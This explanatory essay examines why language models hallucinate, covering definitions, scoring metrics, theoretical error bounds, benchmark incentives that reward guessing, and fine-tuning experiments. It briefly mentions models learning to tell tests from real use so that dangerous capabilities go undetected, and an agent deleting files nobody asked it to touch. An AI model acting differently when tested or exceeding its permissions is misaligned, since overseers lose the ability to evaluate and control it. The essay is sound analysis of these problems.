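# Why frontier language models still hallucinate, and what that implies for the reliability of safety training

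## What hallucination, refusal and safety training are, and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to produce new text, one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Much of what they produce is correct, but they also state falsehoods in the same assured tone, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and their years of work to reduce hallucinations are disputed evidence about how reliable that safety training can become.

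Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On 11 May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They asked for the day and month only if it knew, so saying it didn't know would have fully met the request. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

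### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible, confident statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its stated source. Some hallucinations, like the birthdays, contradict facts about the world, while others contradict the user's prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word has only one.

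A model can contradict its prompt and still be right about the world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001. The model's date is historically correct, but a user who wanted a summary of the text has received an inaccurate one.

A model can also cite a real source that does not support its claim. For example, it might claim that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cite a genuine journal article about something else. The claim may even be true, so a reader who checks only that the article exists will miss the problem. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a definition that fits this case well, in which hallucination depends on whether a response matches the evidence the model should have used, whereas factuality requires a check against the outside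 world.

Papers define the technical labels for hallucination differently. Kalai and colleagues call a contradiction of the prompt "intrinsic" and a contradiction of the training data or of external reality "extrinsic". *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), ties "extrinsic" to the training data alone, and does not count an answer as a hallucination merely because the world has changed since that data was collected. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, uses "extrinsic" for statements that no provided evidence can verify. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a different pair of terms, factuality and faithfulness. Two studies of extrinsic hallucination can therefore count different things, so it is safer to say in plain words what a statement contradicts.

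An error is any wrong output, including a misspelling, and a hallucination is one kind of error. A guess is an answer given without sufficient grounds, and it can be right. A model that guesses someone's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 times, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper. A test that records only right answers will score that lucky guess as if the model knew the date.

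Lying means asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive, but hallucination requires neither that belief nor that intent. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts, it seems more likely to lack a stored date than to be concealing one. A wrong answer alone cannot show whether models ever output a falsehood while their internal states encode the truth.

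### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next word in a huge collection of text by assigning a probability to every possible word. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually follows, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to make the actual word a little more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

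The result is a base model, which continues text in the style of its training text. The training procedure does not label sentences as true or false. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout that text, and base models rarely misspell. A private person's birthday may appear in it only once or not at all, yet a date is still the likely continuation of "He was born on".

Post-training is the training that follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect pairs of requests and good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Developers also have people compare answers to the same request and mark the better one, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. The reward model's scores are used in reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces many answers and an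 algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the human judge by testing whether a result matches the correct answer or a program passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

In each of these methods, the model learns whatever the examples or scores favour, which may not be what the developer intended. If a checker gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Developers can change the examples or the scores to favour admitting uncertainty over guessing. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) of research on when models should decline to answer, describes both approaches. Yang and colleagues replaced a model's wrong or uncertain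 answers with "I don't know" and then fine-tuned the model on the altered set. Kang and colleagues designed a reward that ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to make a model refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions and permissions. It uses the same methods as the rest of post-training. Developers train models on dangerous requests paired with refusals, reward harmless answers over harmful ones, and teach models to put some instructions above others. Staying within permissions matters most for agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent can do damage without writing anything forbidden, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to touch.

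Safety training is only one of several safeguards. A product may also have a filter that blocks dangerous inputs, another that blocks dangerous outputs, and monitoring around both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends such layers because single safeguards fail. However, they complicate the evidence, because when a product declines a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether the model declined it or a filter blocked it.

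### Abstention and refusal

A model that replies "I can't help with that" may be abstaining, because it does not know the answer, or refusing, because the request is harmful or disallowed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes abstention as withholding a definitive answer when a query "cannot be reliably resolved", and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines refusals by their purpose of maintaining safety and ethical standards.

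Whether a model has the information to answer a question is separate from whether it is allowed to answer. It may have ample information about a poison but have to withhold it, or be free to discuss Kalai's birthday but have no information about it. Abstention and refusal can therefore fail separately. A model that answers when it should abstain is liable to hallucinate, while one that complies when it should refuse has failed at safety. A model can also err in the opposite direction, by withholding an answer it could give correctly or refusing a harmless request.

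Much of the literature uses one word for declining out of ignorance and declining because a request is prohibited. Wen and colleagues define abstention as any refusal to answer, and model it as a single decision with three inputs: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the question and response accord with human values. If any of the three falls to zero, the system declines. This definition is sensible for an engineer who wants a system to decline for any good reason. But it is awkward for studying whether we can learn about one failure from training against the other, because using one word for both presupposes an answer. Measurements can also conflate the two, since some studies detect abstention by searching replies for set phrases, and a search for "I cannot" will find both kinds.

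A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training was supposed to prevent. The word implies a deliberate attempt, but most hallucinations happen without one, as when a user who wants someone's correct birthday gets the wrong date.

### Measuring wrong answers

For a question with a single right answer, a model can be right, be wrong or abstain. On 100 such questions, model A might get 60 right and 35 wrong and abstain on 5, while model B might get 55 right and 5 wrong and abstain on 40.

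| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 60% | 55% |
| Error rate: wrong answers out of all questions | 35% | 5% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 25 | 50 |
| Wrong answers out of questions attempted | 35/95 = 37% | 5/60 = 8% |
| Wrong answers out of responses not fully correct | 35/40 = 87.5% | 5/45 = 11% |

A has higher accuracy, but B does better on every other measure. Compared with B, A gives 35 more answers, of which 5 are right and 30 are wrong. A is therefore the better choice only when the benefit of a right answer is more than six times the harm of a wrong one. That might be true for someone brainstorming names for a boat, but not for a pharmacist. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, similarly note that inventing the expansion of an acronym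 does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for a lift. Accuracy rewards guessing because it does not penalise wrong answers.

A ranking by accuracy can favor the model that gives more wrong answers in practice too. OpenAI reported in 2025 that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%.

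The last three rates in the table that divide by something have all gone by the name "hallucination rate", or nearly so. Kalai and colleagues use it in 2026 for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives A 35%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) removes abstentions from the denominator when it counts the responses that get the subject of a question wrong, and the same denominator gives A 37%. The 87.5% follows the formula of Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis:

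hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Here *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. The formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get fully right. It leaves out correct answers, so a model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

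Jackson and colleagues give the models no search tools and instruct them to answer only if confident. Another model then grades the replies. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the correct answer is 24.8, the grader would mark "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. Their main score is right answers minus wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. They acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the first edition, so the score alone can't distinguish a cautious model from a useless one.

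### Measuring confidence and safety

Besides counting wrong answers, researchers can measure whether a model gives usable warning of them. They can take a confidence score from the model's internal probabilities or ask the model for a percentage. Calibration is how closely these scores match how often the model is right. For example, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

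Discrimination is how well a model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Another model might attach 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated if it is often wrong, but a threshold between the two values would catch every mistake. A developer who wants a model to abstain when it should needs discrimination first, because a threshold can only separate answers whose scores differ.

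The usual measure of safety training is attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. If testers submit 200 requests and the model complies with 30, the rate is 15%. The rate depends heavily on which requests the testers chose, how many attempts they allowed for each, and who judged whether the model had complied. Testers also need to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%. Wen and colleagues cite work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a small number of safety examples reduced harmful responses without loss of general ability, while too many made the models overly defensive.

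Reliability is broader than any of these rates. It concerns how consistently, robustly and predictably a system behaves, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. An agent that completes 80 out of 100 tasks may complete the same 80 on every run or a different 80 each time. The average is the same either way, but users can learn which tasks not to give it only if the same ones fail every time.

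Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in 2026. Yet when they asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what the letters PGGB stand for, one answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another a closed-end investment fund and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained. Anyone with a search engine can catch such mistakes, and developers have strong commercial reasons to remove them. Safety failures can be much harder to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected in testing. Hallucination has persisted through years of training even though it is visible, measured and commercially damaging, which raises the question of how reliably training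 removes faults that are rarer and harder to see.

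## Mathematical arguments for why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two parts. They prove that a base model makes errors after pretraining even if every sentence in its training text is true. They then argue that post-training leaves some avoidable errors in place because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" when he presented it in December 2025, so its value depends mostly on how well its assumptions fit real models.

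A language model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that recites random passages from a true training text. But both are bad at what pretraining is meant to achieve, which is to match the probabilities of the language in the training text. A proof that models make errors therefore has to show that a model will make them if it matches these probabilities reasonably well.

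### From recognising errors to making them

Kalai and colleagues start with the Is-It-Valid problem, the task of deciding whether a given statement is valid, which looks easier than writing. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half the items in an Is-It-Valid test come from the training text, which is assumed to contain only valid statements. The other half come from E, with every error equally likely. Someone labelling the items by coin toss would get half of them wrong.

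A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. Write |E| for the number of plausible errors. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, count that as an answer of "valid", and otherwise as an answer of "error". The share of the test that the model gets wrong is err_iiv. The share of errors in the text that the model itself generates is err. For any base model, the two are related as follows:

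err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

A model that misclassifies 10% of the test will therefore generate errors about 20% of the time or more, apart from two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, which is tiny for facts such as birthdays. The second, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. For the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their share of the training text. If these are 70% and 60%, δ is 0.1.

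Suppose a model has no information about a man's birthday, and leave aside "I don't know" as an answer for now. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so it labels every date an error. This misclassifies only the right date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

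The proof treats the two ways of failing the test separately. In the first, the model gives a wrong statement a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. This statement adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because wrong statements make up half the test and each is equally likely to appear. It adds more than twice as much to err, because the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|.

Now suppose the model gives some valid statements probabilities below the threshold, and these make up 30% of the training text. They add 15 percentage points to err_iiv, because the training text supplies half the test. If δ is near 0, the model must also give about 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can't take up much of that, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors, so err is again at least about twice err_iiv.

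The proof does not depend on the model producing one word at a time or on the transformer, the design that most current language models use, so a better architecture alone would not remove the bound. The proof also assumes that the training text is entirely true, which makes the result stronger because real training text contains falsehoods that a model can copy.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

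The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect that. If the model with totals of 70% and 60% scaled down the probabilities of all its high-probability statements until they totalled 60%, and scaled up the rest to compensate, its average pretraining penalty would fall by about 0.02. In general, δ is exactly the initial rate at which the penalty changes under this kind of rescaling. If δ isn't zero, rescaling in one direction or the other reduces the penalty, so the training algorithm has not yet found a minimum.

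This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, which seems safe for a network with billions of parameters. The requirement that the totals match is also weak, because it applies at only one threshold and even a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would meet it. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit the argument. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. But the charts cover only one model on one kind of question, and they don't measure δ.

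Miscalibration (a large δ) removes the guarantee that a model will make errors, but it doesn't make the model truthful. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one wrong date for the man above. Its δ is 1, so the bound falls to zero, but the model is wrong every time. A model that always answers "I don't know" also has a δ of 1 if the training text always gives a date, but it is never wrong.

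### Facts that appear only once

The bound becomes more concrete for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already shown that a calibrated base model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

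Facts the model has seen can help predict its errors. The reasoning comes from a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays it gives only once. A statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being one of those 200, which would leave nothing about that person's birthday in the other 999. So there is also roughly a 20% chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will concern someone whose birthday the text doesn't give. The model can only guess that person's birthday, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

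The model may therefore have memorised the facts that appeared once perfectly, and its errors needn't fall on them. Those facts only indicate how many others are missing. The 20% figure also weights questions by how often they come up in the source. Einstein's birthday comes up often, and models seldom get it wrong. A user who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

The 2024 result did not cover prompts or replies of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues add both in 2025. They write sr for the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability,

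err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million training examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. That leaves an error rate of at least 18% if δ is 0. With only 10,000 examples, the term in N alone subtracts 90 points and the bound is useless, so it applies to large bodies of data.

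Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly at the bound, so the bound can't be much higher than it is. The model memorises every answer in the training data. For questions it hasn't seen, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. The errors come from matching how often people in the training text abstain. A writer who states someone's birthday has usually looked it up, but the model gives one without having done so.

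The theorem assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. That assumption suits birthdays, but many facts are partly predictable. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from 2001. GPT-4o got the university and the general subject right. DeepSeek and Llama also gave wrong titles, and DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and Llama at MIT in 2007. Partial information can bring a guess closer to the truth, but it can also make the remaining error harder to notice.

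Even when no facts are missing, a model may make errors because it can't represent the pattern it needs. For example, trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the two before it. They make the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". The correct continuations are "her mind" and "his mind", so if the two prompts are equally common, a trigram model gets at least half of them wrong.

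DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK seems to be a similar modern case, because language models receive text in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. Reasoning helped because the answer was in the prompt. It can't recover a birthday that the model never saw or decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key. A calibrated model that offers a decryption will nearly always be wrong.

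### What the impossibility results prove

All these bounds allow for a model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple one that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It correctly answers questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "What is 3 + 8?", and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. It is useless for most purposes, but it never hallucinates. The theorem allows this because the model's replies don't match the training text, which makes δ large. Hallucination therefore results from pretraining on the usual objective, and post-training can move a model away from that objective.

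Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli make a stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a "ground truth function", which assigns a correct output to every input. They use a diagonal argument, a standard technique in the theory of computation, to construct a ground truth function that every model gets wrong somewhere. They list all the models as model 1, model 2 and so on, and number the inputs the same way. For input 1, they choose a correct output that differs from model 1's output. For input 2, they choose one that differs from model 2's, and so on down the list, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct output for each input instead differs from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

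The theorem is very general, because the list can include every language model that anyone has proposed. But it takes the list of models first and then constructs a ground truth that each of them gets wrong somewhere, so it doesn't show that every model must get some of the actual facts about birthdays or chemistry wrong. Its definition of hallucination is also much broader than the usual one, because it counts any mismatch with the ground truth. If the ground truth for a question is "3 July", then "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. In the usual sense, a hallucination is a confident falsehood, and the theorem is consistent with a model that avoids these entirely by abstaining on every input.

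The theorem doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong on questions that people ask. The inputs on which a model fails can be infinite in number and still vanishingly rare. For example, a model that failed on every prompt longer than a billion words would fail on infinitely many, but no user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the theorem as a reason to reduce and manage hallucinations instead of trying to eliminate them. That may well be sensible advice for someone who deploys a chatbot today, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

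Banerjee and colleagues (2024) build a specific case from the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. A model that must answer "yes" or "no" to every such question will sometimes be wrong. But a model that can also say "I don't know" could run the program for an hour, answer "yes" if it stops and "I don't know" if it doesn't, and never make a mistake. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which offers a separate impossibility theorem, also describes an argument that reduces the detection of hallucinations to the halting problem. It interprets that argument as a point about how impractical it is to check every output against the facts in real time. These limits restrict how many questions a model can answer correctly, but they don't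 force it to answer the rest.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) study a trade-off between validity (producing no invalid outputs) and breadth (being able to produce the full range of valid ones). Kalai and colleagues summarise these papers as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones.

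Suppose the training data consists of the numbers 8, 24, 40 and 64, and the model has to produce more numbers of the same kind. The rule might be "multiples of 8", "multiples of 4" or "even numbers". A model that produces 10 will be wrong under either of the first two rules. A model that produces only multiples of 8 will be right under all three, but if the rule is "even numbers" it will miss most of them. All three rules fit the data, so the model has to risk either errors or omissions.

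This seems to me the most useful of the impossibility results, because it puts a cost on abstention instead of ignoring it. 

These papers' results support the claim that a model which must answer every question will sometimes be wrong. None of them proves that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, because a model can avoid it by answering only when it has good evidence, though users then get fewer answers.

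### How grading rewards a guess

Even if post-training can teach a model to abstain, deployed models still guess often. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks, most of which use binary grading, giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Students face the same incentive in exams without negative marking, but bluffing has bad consequences for them outside school.

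Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to put the rule in the question. Each prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is

c − (1−c) · t/(1−t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. The table shows what this does to two guesses, one with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 90% chance.

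| Threshold t | Penalty for a mistake | Expected score, 60% guess | Expected score, 90% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the 60% guess earns 0.6 points on average from its successes and loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from its failures. The same guess is worth making under binary grading and not worth making here. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile from 67% confidence.)

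Several national exams use or have used negative marking, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add an explicit threshold, stated in the prompt. If a test penalises mistakes without disclosing by how much, a cautious model may do best under one penalty and a bold model under another, and developers can argue about which penalty is fair. With the threshold in the prompt, one model can do best at every setting by adjusting when it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and testers can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

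Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards (public rankings of models) in June 2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real software problems and a broken fix scores the same as admitting it can't fix the problem. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users' requests out of 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so even there a guess may score higher than "I don't know".

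Kalai and colleagues chose this small sample for its influence, and they acknowledge exceptions. HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, includes some that give credit for "I don't know", such as a test of social bias in which it is often the right answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. But calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that got every question wrong and attached 0% confidence to each answer would be perfectly calibrated.

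Even a very small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, the older o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses x points, the older model scores 24 − 75x per 100 questions and the newer one 22 − 26x, so the newer model leads once x exceeds about 0.04. With a penalty of a full point, the scores are −51 and −4. A model that always abstained would beat both with a score of 0, though neither model was answering under that scoring rule.

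The comparison shows that accuracy scores hide guessing, but not that they caused it, since the two models differ in many other ways. Kalai and colleagues themselves write in OpenAI's post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A benchmark can influence a model only through the model's developers, if they train on similar rewards or choose to release the version with the best scores. Experiments that change the reward and then measure guessing are better evidence about the cause than a survey of benchmarks.

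### Whether new scoring would be enough

Kalai and colleagues argue that a good hallucination test isn't enough, and that the main benchmarks need to change. They contrast hallucination with a model's habit of opening too many answers with "Certainly". A single test can fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But abstaining loses points on every test with binary grading, so a developer who improves a model's score on one hallucination benchmark may lower its scores on dozens of others. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because a model whose search finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

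But hallucination has declined while the old scoring was still in use. Kalai and colleagues report in OpenAI's post that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when it reasons, and that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini on SimpleQA, with slightly lower accuracy. OpenAI evidently accepted that loss. A reader commenting on *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, The Algorithmic Bridge's review of the paper, objects more bluntly, calling the paper a "giant cope" that blames the evaluations for a fault in the technology. That is unfair to the first half of the paper, which traces errors to pretraining itself. The objection is stronger against the second half, since developers choose their own training rewards and needn't copy the scoring of a public leaderboard.

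What persistent hallucination can tell us about safety training depends on what developers rewarded. If models kept guessing even though developers consistently rewarded abstention, that would be evidence that training struggles to remove an unwanted behaviour. But if developers mostly rewarded correct answers, guessing is roughly the behaviour they trained for. The scoring argument supports the second account, but the progress under old scoring suggests that developers have been pursuing both correct answers and abstention, which makes the evidence harder to interpret.

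Human feedback can reward confidence too. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who compare answers often prefer a confident, fluent one to a hedged one, and reward models trained on their choices favour the same answers. Changing how GPQA is scored would not change this. Automatic graders also make mistakes, and sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct. If a grader accepted one wrong answer in ten, a nominal confidence threshold of 75% for answering would in practice be about 72%. This small change favours guessing, and it would be larger for a model that had learned which wrong answers the grader accepts.

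The scoring rule also has only three categories, while a useful reply may fall between them. A model asked for Kalai's birthday could truthfully say "sometime in autumn" if it had evidence for only that much. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but say that three categories are better than two. Their behavioural calibration allows such replies in principle, because the model must give the most useful answer in which its confidence is at least t. Someone would still have to decide how many points to give a partial answer such as "autumn".

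A harder problem, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, is that a model may not detect when a question is beyond its abilities. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son, saying "he is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. In an altered version, the mother dies in the crash, so the surgeon can be the father. The review says models answer the original correctly but get the easier version wrong, for example by replying that the surgeon is the boy's other mother. They have seen the original many times and apply its solution to a question that only resembles it. The review concludes that hallucinations won't fall meaningfully until someone solves the general problem of unfamiliar questions.

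That conclusion is too strong, given that newer models already hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues do list unfamiliar questions among the causes of error, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead. They also argue that recognising one's limits can be easier than answering correctly. A small model that knows no Māori can say "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be. But the riddle differs from the case of the model that knows no Māori, because here the model has plenty of relevant-looking material and no obvious sign that it doesn't apply.

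A penalty can't help much in such a case unless the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model is 90% confident on a group of unfamiliar questions but gets only 40% of them right. With a threshold of 75%, it will answer them all and lose an average of 1.4 points per question. Training on that score would reward abstaining on those questions, but the model could learn to do so only if something in its internal state distinguished them from the familiar questions on which 90% confidence is justified.

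The incentives to adopt the new scoring are also weak. The Algorithmic Bridge asks why companies in a competitive market would do extra work to make their products' flaws more visible. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, which Kalai and colleagues quote, had already found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". Kalai and colleagues have since made their case in *Nature*, under a title that blames accuracy scoring. Persuading the owners of the main leaderboards to change their scoring would remove one reason to guess, but developers would still have to train models whose confidence is a good guide to when they are wrong.

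## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to guessing

Researchers can test the scoring argument by changing how they train a model and then counting its guesses. Most of these experiments use small open models and short questions, so they are easy to repeat and grade. They can show whether training creates a habit of guessing because the models being compared differ only in their training.

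### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Even correct examples can teach a model to guess. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to give someone's correct birthday, but the model learned nothing about that person in pretraining. The model is then learning to produce a date without any basis for it.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of such examples on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They first asked the model each question 170 times, with varied prompts and some randomness, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. About 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of questions with correct answers, equal in size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

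The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best accuracy, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the copies had learned few of the unknown facts, and these did little harm to accuracy. After 50 passes, the copies had memorised everything, and the unknown facts did a lot of harm. The accuracy of a copy trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had answered reliably.

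The damage also extended to types of question absent from the fine-tuning data, where it was a little over a third as large. Learning where obscure places are could therefore make a model worse at naming company founders.

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to answer without a basis, but memorising many arbitrary facts might also disrupt those a model has already stored. Other experiments give some support to both explanations. Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's replies to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data, which suggests a learned habit. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned names became more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which looks more like disruption of stored facts.

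If the habit explanation is right, training a model to answer unfamiliar questions differently should change the habit. Gekhman and colleagues took a fine-tuning set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At the point of best accuracy, the model trained on the original answers got 43% of test questions right and 57% wrong. The model trained on the replaced answers answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all the questions, it got about 36% right and 22% wrong, and abstained on 41%.

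The change avoided about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost about 7 right ones. A user would be better off with it unless a right answer did more than five times as much good as a wrong one did harm. The gain lasted through 50 passes, by which point the first copy's accuracy had fallen to 38.8%, while the second was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model giving short answers, not longer writing, where one reply may mix familiar and unfamiliar facts.

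### Reinforcement learning on solvable problems

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning and usually reward only correct answers. If every training problem has a solution, "I don't know" is never rewarded, even though the model should sometimes say it elsewhere.

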